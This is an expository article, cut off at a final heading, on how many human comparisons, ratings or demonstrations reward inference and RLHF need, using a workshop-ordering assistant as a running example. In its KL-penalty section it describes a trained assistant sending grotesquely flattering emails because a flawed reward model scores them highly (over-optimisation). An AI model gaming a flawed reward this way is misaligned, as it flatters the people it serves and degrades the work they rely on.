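# How much human feedback reward inference needs: sample size, cost and supervision

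## Inferring a reward function from human answers

Reward inference uses a person's answers, corrections or demonstrations to estimate what that person wants. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives each possible behaviour of an AI system a numerical score for how good it is. Engineers then train the system to behave in ways that score highly. The method exists because people find such a rule very hard to write down. Few could list in advance everything that makes one reply to a customer better than another, but most can read two replies and pick the better one.

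The usual form of the method for language models, the systems behind chatbots, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating good examples and practicing on problems with checkable solutions.

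### Rewards, policies and regret

Suppose an assistant orders parts for the owner of a small workshop and emails suppliers on her behalf. She cares about how fast the part arrives, how much money the order saves and how polite the email is, each scored from 0 to 10. Her reward is 0.5 times speed, plus 0.3 times saving, plus 0.2 times politeness. She has never put these weights into words, and the assistant does not know them. For today's order, the assistant has three options.

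| Behaviour | Speed | Saving | Politeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush order, courteous email | 9 | 2 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Rush order, blunt email | 9 | 2 | 5 | 6.1 |
| Standard order, blunt email | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5.1 |

A policy is the assistant's rule for choosing what to do, and it may involve chance, such as "rush the order nine times in ten". Regret is the reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one. Always sending the blunt rush order has a regret of 1.0, and always sending the standard order has a regret of 2.0. A policy is near-optimal if its regret is below a stated tolerance, ε (epsilon). If ε is 1.2, always sending the blunt rush order is near-optimal, although the owner would have liked something better, and always sending the standard order is not.

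### Kinds of human answer

The assistant could learn the owner's weights by showing her two orders and asking which is better. Each such comparison yields at most one bit of information. It could instead ask her to rate a single order, say from 1 to 5. A rating can carry more information, but it depends on what the person takes a 4 to mean. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, notes that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as secondary data.

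A demonstration requires more of the person, who has to place the order herself. If she chose well, her order is at least as good as every alternative open to her, including ones that nobody would have thought to ask about, but it doesn't show how much better it is. She also has to be able to do the task, which is often harder than judging it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, recommends comparisons for the many tasks that people find hard to demonstrate or score, such as those where a trainer can watch and compare two clips of an agent, each lasting a second or two.

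When the owner corrects the assistant's work or explains what was wrong with it, the assistant learns that the new version is better than the old one and where the problem was. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model used only 100 written comments on summaries to produce revised summaries, then trained on the revisions. Human evaluators preferred its output to human-written summaries 51% of the time, give or take 5 points, compared with 44% when the model trained on its unrevised summaries. Writing 100 comments takes more work than clicking 100 times, so the number of answers means little unless we also know what kind they were.

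### The Bradley-Terry model

People disagree about which of two options is better. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge replies for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors whose answers went into training agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Any method that infers rewards from comparisons must therefore account for people sometimes choosing the option that their own reward function ranks lower.

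The standard account is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The blunt rush order (6.1) scores 1.0 higher than the standard order (5.1), so the owner picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The courteous rush order scores 2.0 higher than the standard one, which raises the probability to 88%. Inference reverses this calculation. If 73 of 100 answers favour the blunt rush order over the standard one, the difference in scores that makes those answers most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.0.

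A single comparison is therefore weak evidence. Two people who share the owner's rewards and each follow the formula would agree with each other about the blunt rush order and the standard one 61% of the time. Agreement of 73% in the InstructGPT data would correspond to a gap of about 1.6 if every pair had the same gap and all the disagreement came from this kind of noise.

That second "if" is doubtful, because some contractors may have wanted different things. The model also assumes that each person's preferences come from one fixed set of numbers. Lambert objects that real preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the choices are complex, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The formula is an approximation that often works well, and the guarantees that mathematicians derive from it hold only to the extent that the approximation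 is accurate.

### Training a policy in two stages

RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains a policy on the reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of posts on the website Reddit. Their reward model was a language model altered to output a single number for a post and its summary. Training adjusted it to make the recorded answers as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, by minimising

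$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

averaged over the data, where σ is the function that turned a difference of 1.0 into 73% above.

The number of human answers used to train a reward model depends on whether one counts rankings or comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine replies to a prompt (a user's request) and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four replies contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so their 33,000 prompts yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. But the comparisons within one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

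In the second stage the policy produces replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The policy usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate demonstrations. Training maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the new policy and π_ref the one it started from. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows large when the new policy favours replies that the old one almost never gave. The number β sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

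Suppose the assistant starts by sending the standard order 60% of the time, the blunt rush order 30% and the courteous one 10%, for an average regret of 1.5. With β at 1, the solution changes these shares to 28%, 38% and 34%, and the average regret falls to 0.94. With β at 0.25, the courteous order's share is 95% and the average regret is 0.06.

A weak penalty looks better here because the rewards in this calculation are correct. The reward model could be wrong about a fourth option, an email of grotesque flattery that the assistant originally sent once in a thousand orders. If no comparison included such an email and the reward model wrongly scored it at 10, the trained assistant would send it about 6% of the time with β at 1, and almost every time with β at 0.25. Engineers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while the behaviour gets worse. The penalty guards against this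 by keeping the policy near the kinds of output that people compared. Coverage is how well those comparisons include what the trained policy will produce.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that one can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, because the solution above lets one compute a reward from the policy's probabilities. Their method, DPO, simplifies the computation but still needs the human comparisons.

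### Why thousands of answers can steer millions of outputs

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error and needs far more judgements than people could supply. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels in their second stage. Sampling 64 replies to each prompt would require about two million scores. A reward model can produce these without further human work because it has learned to generalise from pairs of replies that people judged to replies that nobody has read.

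In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated movement with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment. The agents learned some new behaviours from about an hour of human time. Scoring has since become routine at a larger scale. In the experiments for *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an existing reward model judged 278,496 pairs of outputs.

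However, the two million scores contain no new information about what people want. If the comparisons left the reward model wrong about flattery, it will repeat that error however many scores it produces. More human answers about flattery might correct the error.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited answers may fit several reward functions. Suppose the owner demonstrates today's order by sending the courteous rush request. Her true weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) make that the best of the three options, but so do weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.1 each for saving and politeness. So an assistant with the second set of weights would have no regret today, even though those weights are wrong.

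Tomorrow one supplier offers overnight delivery at a very high price (speed 9, saving 0), and another offers slightly later delivery at a low price (speed 7, saving 9). Both emails are equally blunt and score 5. The cheaper offer scores higher under the owner's weights, 7.2 to 5.5, but the wrong weights favor overnight delivery, 7.7 to 7.0. The assistant uses the wrong weights, so it pays for overnight delivery. This mistake has a regret of 1.7, and today's demonstration could not have prevented it.

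Other differences between reward functions never matter. Adding 100 to every reward changes no choice and no Bradley-Terry probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that, for language models, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the KL penalty. The best policy stays the same because it never has to choose between replies to different prompts. Identifying a reward function means determining it up to harmless differences of this kind.

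Which differences between reward functions are harmless depends on how the reward is used. Doubling every reward doesn't change the behaviour of an assistant that always takes the best option, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β, which was disastrous in the flattery example. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose unknown rewards combine with a known reward for each task. The known part fixes the scale, so two candidates for the unknown part lead to the same best behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant.

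The kind of answer matters too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what each source of data leaves undetermined about the reward function, even with infinite data. Suppose a courier is punctual half the time, and the workshop owner values a punctual delivery at 8 and a late one at 2. If the two values were swapped, the average would still be 5, so she would choose the same courier and no demonstration could reveal the swap. But if the courier improved to 90% punctuality, the true average would rise to 7.4 while the swapped one would fall to 2.6. One comparison between a punctual and a late delivery would have revealed the swap.

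Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. Choices that are always correct reveal only how a person ranks the options. When a person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, they are more frequent on close calls, so the error rate also shows how much better one option is than another. An assistant needs this information when it has to weigh risks. The advantage depends on the noise having exactly that form and on each pair being compared many times, so it is much less certain with real people and finite data.

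### Answers, mistakes and checks

Amin and colleagues also describe a procedure that shows how many different things "the amount of human feedback" can mean. When a task arrives, the agent proposes a policy and the person examines it. If the policy's regret is below ε, nothing more happens. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

If the workshop assistant handles 500 orders this way and gets 12 wrong while learning, the owner has given 12 demonstrations, which are the answers it learns from. She has also made 500 checks, since she had to look at every order to find the mistakes. The number of answers equals the number of mistakes only because she gives one demonstration for each mistake. If she had instead answered 60 comparisons before the assistant placed any order, she would have given 60 answers without the assistant making any mistakes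 or her checking any orders.

Checking can be quicker than answering, because the owner only has to decide whether an order is acceptable, without saying how bad it is or what would have been better. Measuring supervision requires a stricter standard than the one Amin and colleagues suggest, under which a poor policy arguably should not count as a mistake if the person fails to notice it. If the owner inspected one order in ten, she would make 50 checks and could expect to catch about one of the 12 mistakes, but she would still pay for the other 11. Her oversight burden is all the time she spends answering, checking and correcting. A better assistant reduces the time she spends correcting, but she does not automatically learn which orders she can stop reading.

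## How many answers it takes to identify a reward function

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose a reward function is a weighted sum of d known features, and each weight lies between −1 and 1. The workshop owner's features are speed, saving and politeness, so d = 3. To know a weight to within ε, the assistant has to place it in an interval of width 2ε. The range of each weight contains 1/ε such intervals, so there are (1/ε)^d combinations for all d weights.

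A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a series of n answers can come out in at most 2ⁿ ways, and the assistant can draw only one conclusion from each. To cover every combination, 2ⁿ must be at least (1/ε)^d, which means

$$n \ge d \log_2 \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

If ε is 0.01, each weight takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 answers. Ten weights take about 66 answers and 1,000 weights about 6,600, however good the questions are. By this count, halving ε adds only one answer per weight, and doubling the number of weights doubles the total.

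Well-chosen questions come close to this minimum if the person never errs. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds m weights with on the order of m log(√m/ε) comparisons. It uses binary search, so each question tests the middle of the remaining range and each answer halves that range. Suppose the assistant knows that saving matters to the owner no more than speed does, so the ratio of the saving weight to the speed weight is between 0 and 1. (The true ratio is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.) The assistant asks her to choose between an order that is 5 points faster and one that saves 10 points more. She picks the saving, so the ratio is above 0.5. When the assistant raises the speed advantage to 7.5 points, she picks the speed, so the ratio is below 0.75. At 6.25 points she picks the speed again, which leaves a ratio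 between 0.5 and 0.625.

Comparisons that were not chosen to identify the weights may reveal nothing about them. Ge and colleagues describe a source of pairs in which one option always beats the other on every feature. If none of the owner's weights is negative, she will prefer an order that is faster, cheaper and more politely worded, whatever those weights are. The assistant would learn nothing more about her weights from a million such answers, yet it could predict her next answer about such a pair perfectly. Predicting answers is generally easier than identifying the weights. Without noise, Ge and colleagues need only on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε answers to predict all but a fraction ε of further answers from the same source, with probability 1 − δ.

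The one-bit limit applies only to yes-or-no answers. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers comparisons that also record the degree of preference. In the best case, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen behaviours are then enough to identify a reward function with p features, much as p equations are enough for p unknowns. According to the paper, real datasets will probably need many more, because engineers usually don't know which behaviours to choose or whether the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

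### Seven demonstrations for a thousand weights

Amin and colleagues prove that an agent choosing its own tasks can identify a person's reward function to within ε after on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. This seems to violate the counting limit, because the formula does not include the number of weights.

Their proof translates easily to the workshop. Suppose the owner has a private attitude to each of 1,000 suppliers, a number between −1 and 1, and that doing without a supplier is worth 0. The assistant draws up a sheet that attaches a known bonus or charge to each supplier, and she marks each one "keep" or "drop". She keeps a supplier if her attitude plus the bonus is above zero. (In the paper, the suppliers are states of an environment. In each state the person can either stay for good or move to a reference state with a reward of zero.)

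Suppose she values a supplier at 0.3. The first sheet has no charges or bonuses, so she keeps the supplier, and the assistant learns that her value for it lies between 0 and 1. The second sheet charges 0.5 for that supplier and she drops it, which narrows the range to between 0 and 0.5. The third charges 0.25 and she keeps it, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.5. Because every supplier has its own charge or bonus, each sheet halves the range for all of them at once. After k sheets, the midpoint of each range is off by at most 1/2^k. Seven sheets bring the error below 0.008, whether she has ten suppliers or 1,000.

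The number of demonstrations needed can stay the same as the number of weights grows only because each demonstration answers one question per supplier. Seven sheets with 1,000 marks each contain 7,000 yes-or-no answers, slightly more than the 6,600 required by the counting argument. Filling them in takes the owner 100 times as much work as filling in seven sheets for ten suppliers. Demonstrations in Amin and colleagues' formal model are as demanding, since each one shows what the person would do from every starting state. Someone who could show only one run at a time would have to show many runs.

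The theorem also assumes that the agent is free to invent tasks. Amin and colleagues examine an agent that can set the bonuses but cannot change the available options. Its guaranteed accuracy depends on how much those options differ, and if they all have the same consequences, the agent learns nothing whatever bonuses it sets. When the agent has no say in the tasks, the bound again depends on the number of weights, d, and the agent makes on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case.

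### The price of noise

Binary search is fragile because one wrong answer makes it discard the half of the range that contains the true value, and it never goes back. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people err most often when comparing options with nearly equal rewards, and binary search moves toward those comparisons as it narrows the range.

The usual remedy, which Ge and colleagues build into their algorithm for noisy answers, is to repeat each question and go by the majority. Suppose a person picks option A with probability p each time, independently. Over n answers the number of As typically strays from its average by √(np(1−p)). It grows more slowly than n because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing by n gives the typical error in the share of As:

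$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p near one half, this is about 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points after 100 answers, 2.5 points after 400 and half a point after 10,000. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers.

Now suppose that people really prefer one reply to another by 55 to 45, and a company wants to tell this from an even split. It adopts two common standards. If there is no preference, it should wrongly announce one at most 5% of the time (5% significance), and if the split is really 55:45, it should notice 80% of the time (80% power). To meet the first standard, it announces a preference only if the share differs from 50% by more than 1.96 typical errors. To meet the second, the true share of 55% has to lie a further 0.84 typical errors beyond that threshold. The difference of 0.05 must cover both margins:

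$$0.05 = \frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times 0.497}{\sqrt{n}}$$

So √n is about 28 and n is about 780. With that many answers, the company announces a preference if one reply wins more than 53.5% of the time. The same calculation for other splits shows how quickly the required number of answers grows.

| True split | Bradley-Terry reward gap | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 73 : 27 | 1.0 | 35 |
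| 60 : 40 | 0.41 | 194 |
| 55 : 45 | 0.20 | about 780 |
| 51 : 49 | 0.04 | about 19,600 |
| 50.25 : 49.75 | 0.01 | about 314,000 |

Halving the reward gap between two options means it takes about four times as many answers to tell which is better, and better statistics cannot change this. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that the decision takes at least 4(1−2α)²/g² answers if people answer with full attention, where g is the reward gap and α is the acceptable chance of choosing the wrong option. For a gap of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 81 answers, even if the learner already knows the size of the gap and only needs to find out which option is better.

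Noise also raises the counting bound. An answer that is right 55% of the time carries at most 0.0072 bits, so one bit takes about 140 such answers. Identifying the ten weights that needed 66 perfect answers takes at least 9,200 of these. Xing proves a general limit of this kind, which holds even when each question depends on earlier answers.

### Differences that people miss

Repeating a question averages out random slips, but it doesn't help if people keep missing the same thing. Suppose two draft emails to a supplier look alike, except that a sentence near the end of one commits the owner to a large minimum order. She reads quickly, usually misses it, and picks the safer email 55% of the time. After 780 answers there is enough data to show that she leans slightly towards the safer one, and the Bradley-Terry model converts that into a reward gap of 0.2. If she had read both emails properly,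 the gap might have been 4.

Xing models this by multiplying the true reward gap by an attention factor, which is 0.05 in this example. The information in each answer shrinks with the square of that factor, so a tenth of the attention yields about a hundredth of the information. The assistant would therefore learn more from fewer, slower answers. More answers cannot separate the reward gap from the attention factor, because the choices depend only on their product.

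Uneven attention can even put the fitted rewards in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, because B's advantage over C is easy to see. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but when each pair comes up equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their total wins. If people judge each pair 100 times, B wins 128 times and A wins 120, so the fit ranks B first. More answers in the same proportions would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

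Xing looked for traces of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' replies. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in preferences was circular, a pattern that no single reward function can reproduce. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically clear but small, and it may come from pooling different people and prompts, which can also create circular preferences. So the Bradley-Terry model looks like a fair approximation to these votes. But this is little evidence that the voters noticed what mattered, because a defect that everyone overlooks doesn't create circular preferences.

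### An error bound for all the weights

The calculations for noisy answers so far concern one pair of options, while a reward model has to learn many weights at once from comparisons of many different pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the standard bound for this problem when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They fit the weights by the usual Bradley-Terry method. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error satisfies

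$$\|\hat{\theta} - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_D + \lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}$$

θ* is the true weights, θ̂ is the estimate, d is the number of weights and n is the number of comparisons. C is a constant that is the same for every problem. B is an upper limit on the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and L is an upper limit on the norm of any option's features. These limits give γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). (The lemma prints LB where its proof uses 2LB.) γ is the value that p(1−p) from the earlier formula takes for the most lopsided pair the limits allow.

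The subscript on the left sets how the error is measured. The matrix Σ_D records how the compared pairs differed. It is the average of xxᵀ over all pairs, where x is the difference between the two options' features. If λ is zero, the left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap across the pairs that people compared. Suppose the owner's pairs usually differed by 4 points of speed but only 0.2 points of politeness. An error in her politeness weight would then have to be 20 times as large as an error in her speed weight to add as much to the left side. If the pairs never differed in politeness, the bound with λ at zero would not limit the error in that weight. A positive λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, makes errors in every direction count, but it also adds the term λB² on the right.

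With λ at zero, the error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the comparisons needed, as in the counting bound, but halving the error takes four times as many comparisons instead of one more per weight. Ignoring constants, an error of ε takes d/ε² comparisons. For an error of 0.01, that is 100,000 comparisons for ten weights and 10 million for 1,000. Zhu and colleagues add that their result is optimal by a lower-bound argument, so a better method would not change this dependence on d and n. A small error by this measure doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the reward will behave well.

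The factor γ can make the bound extremely pessimistic. If the largest possible reward gap is 2, γ is about 0.1. If the largest gap is 10, γ is about 0.00005, and the bound on the number of comparisons rises more than five-million-fold. People almost always give the same answer when the gap is 10, so those answers carry little information. The bound is calculated as if every pair had the largest possible gap, so real data should usually require far fewer comparisons.

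### Ranking several options at once

A person who has read four replies can rank them all with little extra effort. Zhu and colleagues analyse rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry. In this model, the person picks a favourite from K options with probability proportional to e^(reward), then picks from the rest in the same way until all are ranked.

One can fit the reward to whole rankings of K options or, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true weights and that using whole rankings gives the more accurate estimate when there are many rankings. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, this advantage was larger for rankings of nine options than for four.

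Their bounds do not show how many separate comparisons a ranking is worth. The bound for rankings split into pairs depends on the number of rankings and doesn't improve as the rankings get longer. The bound for whole rankings gets worse with length, by a factor of K⁴ under the square root, where K is the number of replies ranked. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof. The number of possible orders does limit how much information a ranking can carry. Four replies have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits, although it contains six pairs. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate yes-or-no answers could carry. Zhu and colleagues also cite advice that people should rank no more than seven options at a time.

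### Features that nobody has listed

Every bound so far assumes that someone has already listed the right features. Zhu and colleagues get their features from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, which turns each prompt and reply into a fixed list of numbers. Only the weights on those numbers then have to be learned from human answers.

Engineers who are unsure which features matter can start with a long list and use the answers to find the few that do. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) show in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that this takes far fewer answers than the length of the list suggests. With d candidate features and n answers, the best achievable squared error is normally proportional to d/n. If only k of the features matter, it falls to (k/n) log(d/k). For ten relevant features among 1,000 candidates, k log(d/k) is about 46, so the same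 accuracy takes roughly a twentieth of the answers, constants aside. The counting argument also implies a large reduction, since it takes about 78 bits to specify which ten of the 1,000 features matter and another 66 to fix their weights, compared with 6,600 bits for all 1,000 weights.

The ten relevant features must be on the list. Suppose the owner avoids suppliers who pay their staff late, but no feature records late payment, and the cheapest suppliers tend to pay late. The assistant will see her turn down cheap offers and conclude that she cares little about saving. More answers of the same kind will strengthen that conclusion. A comment from her about why she turned down an offer would help.

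### Bounds for neural reward models

The theory is much weaker for neural reward models, which learn their features and weights together. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term for how sharply the reward curves as the parameters change, which does not shrink as people give more answers. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee finding the right parameters, even with unlimited data.

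Other bounds cover general classes of reward function and concern only how many pairs the model ranks correctly. The bound in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives no guarantee for pairs whose true reward gap is below some threshold and limits the errors on the rest. That limit grows with the complexity of the class, and it shrinks with the square of the threshold and with how well the comparisons connect the options. For example, if people compared six suppliers only within two separate groups of three, their answers would not be enough to rank all six.

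Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that engineers cannot compute most such bounds, because the formulas require either the complexity of everything the network could represent or the true parameters, which nobody knows. Their own bound uses the learned parameters and replaces each option's features with the gradient of its reward, meaning how much the reward would change if each parameter moved slightly. The bound shrinks to zero as answers accumulate, provided that the compared pairs vary in every direction of the parameter space. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that replaces Σ_D measures the variation in the direction where the pairs vary least.

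That condition excludes the reward models that matter most, those built from large language models, because they have billions of parameters and are trained on far fewer human answers. With n comparisons, the pairs can vary in at most n directions, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever a model has more parameters than comparisons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound gives no guarantee in that case.

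The work is more useful as a guide to choosing questions. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with only 84 parameters for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and used the simulator's reward function in place of a person. After 100 comparisons, the model ranked 73% of pairs correctly. Another 50 random comparisons raised this to 77%, while 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue instead raised it to 96%. This was one small test with no human answers, and finding that eigenvalue for a large network is an unsolved computational problem.

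### Reward functions that no finite sample can teach

For some classes of reward function, no finite number of answers is enough. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, identify these classes in a simple setting where each reply is either acceptable or not. An existing model writes k candidate replies to a prompt, each acceptable with probability at least γ, and the learner must pick an acceptable one. The learner is trained on m earlier prompts, each with k candidate replies among which a person has marked the acceptable ones.

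The alignment dimension of a class of reward functions is the length of the longest list of pairs of replies on which the person's verdicts can be independent. This means that for every way of choosing one reply from each pair as the good one, some reward function in the class accepts all the chosen replies and rejects the other reply in each pair. The verdict on one pair then gives no clue about the verdicts on the others. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

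If the owner's tastes could be anything at all, the assistant can learn nothing about one pair from her verdict on another. However many replies she marks, far more pairs remain, so a new prompt will probably bring replies from pairs she has never judged, and the assistant can only guess. Hanneke and colleagues show that if there are at least 4mk² pairs, then for some reward function in the class, the assistant has at least a 2/7 chance of learning a rule that fails on at least 1/8 of prompts.

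If the alignment dimension is a finite number d, the learner can use a tournament. It first uses the marked replies to train a comparator, which tells an acceptable reply from an unacceptable one. It then compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If the comparator is right whenever exactly one of the two is acceptable, each acceptable reply beats all the unacceptable ones, so an acceptable reply wins the tournament. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes about (k²/ε)(d + log(1/δ)) prompts, where ε is now the share of prompts on which the learner may fail. If half of the model's replies are acceptable and both ε and δ are 5%, eight candidates are enough, and a dimension of 10 requires roughly 17,000 prompts, ignoring constants. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the best possible number of prompts and the case of graded rewards and comparisons. Their theorem also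 assumes that the person marks replies without error and that the class contains the true reward function.

The alignment dimension can be zero even when no finite number of answers would identify the reward function. In a version of one of the paper's examples, the owner always accepts a plain confirmation email, but whether she accepts a joking one depends unpredictably on the supplier. The assistant sends the plain email whenever it is among the candidates. If every candidate is the joking email, it sends that, because a large enough set of candidates almost certainly includes an acceptable one. The assistant will hardly ever make a mistake, even though it asks her no questions. To identify her reward function, it would have to ask about every supplier she might ever use.

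## How many answers near-optimal behaviour takes

### Differences that change the choice

An assistant can choose well long before it knows exactly what a person wants. In the binary search described earlier, the workshop owner's first answer showed that her saving weight is more than half her speed weight. That settles the earlier choice between overnight delivery (speed 9, saving 0) and the cheaper offer (speed 7, saving 9), because the cheaper offer is better whenever the saving weight is more than 2/9 (0.22) of the speed weight. Finding the ratio of the two weights to within 0.01 would take six answers.

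The exact ratio matters only when two options nearly tie, and then a wrong choice loses little reward. Suppose the owner's true ratio is 0.6. If one order is 5.8 points faster and another saves 10 points more, the second is better by only 0.1, so she can accept either if she tolerates a regret of 0.2. By the earlier calculation, telling which option is better takes about 780 noisy answers when the reward gap is 0.2 and about 314,000 when it is 0.01, so her tolerance lets her avoid almost all of that work.

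Bad options don't need precise scores either. Suppose the assistant compares 1,000 suppliers with one the owner already likes, and each of the 1,000 is worse by 1.0. At the same error rates, rejecting each one takes about 35 answers, or 35,000 in total. Measuring all of them finely enough to detect a gap of 0.2 would take 780,000 answers.

These savings depend on which orders the assistant will face, and they don't change how the number of answers grows with precision in the worst case. If the best option beats the next by slightly more than ε, the assistant still needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to tell them apart.

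### Separating human answers from practice

A system that acts over many steps also has to learn how its environment responds, which can take millions of trials. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the number of human answers need not grow with the number of trials. Their environment gives no rewards, so the learner consults a program called the preference-to-reward interface whenever it needs a reward for something it has done.

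The interface keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far and stores one random run of the task as a baseline. When the learner submits a new run, the interface uses each function on the list to calculate how much better the run is than the baseline. If the functions roughly agree, the interface returns a number without asking anyone. If they disagree, people compare the run with the baseline many times. The interface then converts the share of comparisons the new run wins into a reward gap and removes the functions that no longer fit.

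Suppose the workshop assistant practises on simulated orders. Because the owner's reward has only three weights, her answers about a few varied orders determine the value of all the others. After that, the assistant could practise on ten thousand orders or ten million without asking her anything more. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of answers is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d_E^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}$$

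Here d_E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of runs in which each run's reward is still uncertain given the rewards of the earlier runs. When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, d_E is about d. g(ε) is the error in rewards that the learner can tolerate and still find a policy with regret below ε, and α is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the possible reward gaps. The formula does not include the amount of practice.

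The number of answers can still be very large. For an environment with S situations, A actions and runs of H steps, Wang and colleagues derive bounds on the order of H³SA/ε² practice runs and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) answers. The slope α is at most 1/4, so the bound on answers is at least 16SA/H times the bound on runs, ignoring constants. With 100 situations, ten actions and ten steps, that is at least 1,600 answers per run. A better algorithm might need far fewer. Wang and colleagues give one whose bound on answers grows in proportion to the eluder dimension instead of its cube, but also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

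The method also requires engineers to know how reward gaps translate into choice probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that if this relationship could take either of two forms, even unlimited answers may not determine the best policy. The same is true if people never err, since perfect comparisons reveal only a ranking, not the size of the reward gaps.

### Fast convergence

Theorists call convergence fast when the number of answers needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. Ignoring constants, a reduction in ε from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the requirement from 100 answers to a million at the slow rate, but only from 10 to 1,000 at the fast rate.

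Another measure is the total regret of all the policies a system uses while it learns. This total typically grows as the square root or the logarithm of the number of choices, T.

| Choices made (T) | Total regret growing as √T | Total regret growing as log T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

With logarithmic regret, the second half of those million choices adds 0.7 to the total, compared with 293 at the slower rate. The system almost stops making serious mistakes, but a person may still have to check every choice to catch the rest.

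Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that, under suitable conditions, a bound on total regret also bounds the number of samples needed. If total regret after T choices is √T, the average per choice is 1/√T, which falls below ε after 1/ε² choices. If the total is log T, the average falls below ε after 1/ε choices, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Why the KL penalty speeds learning

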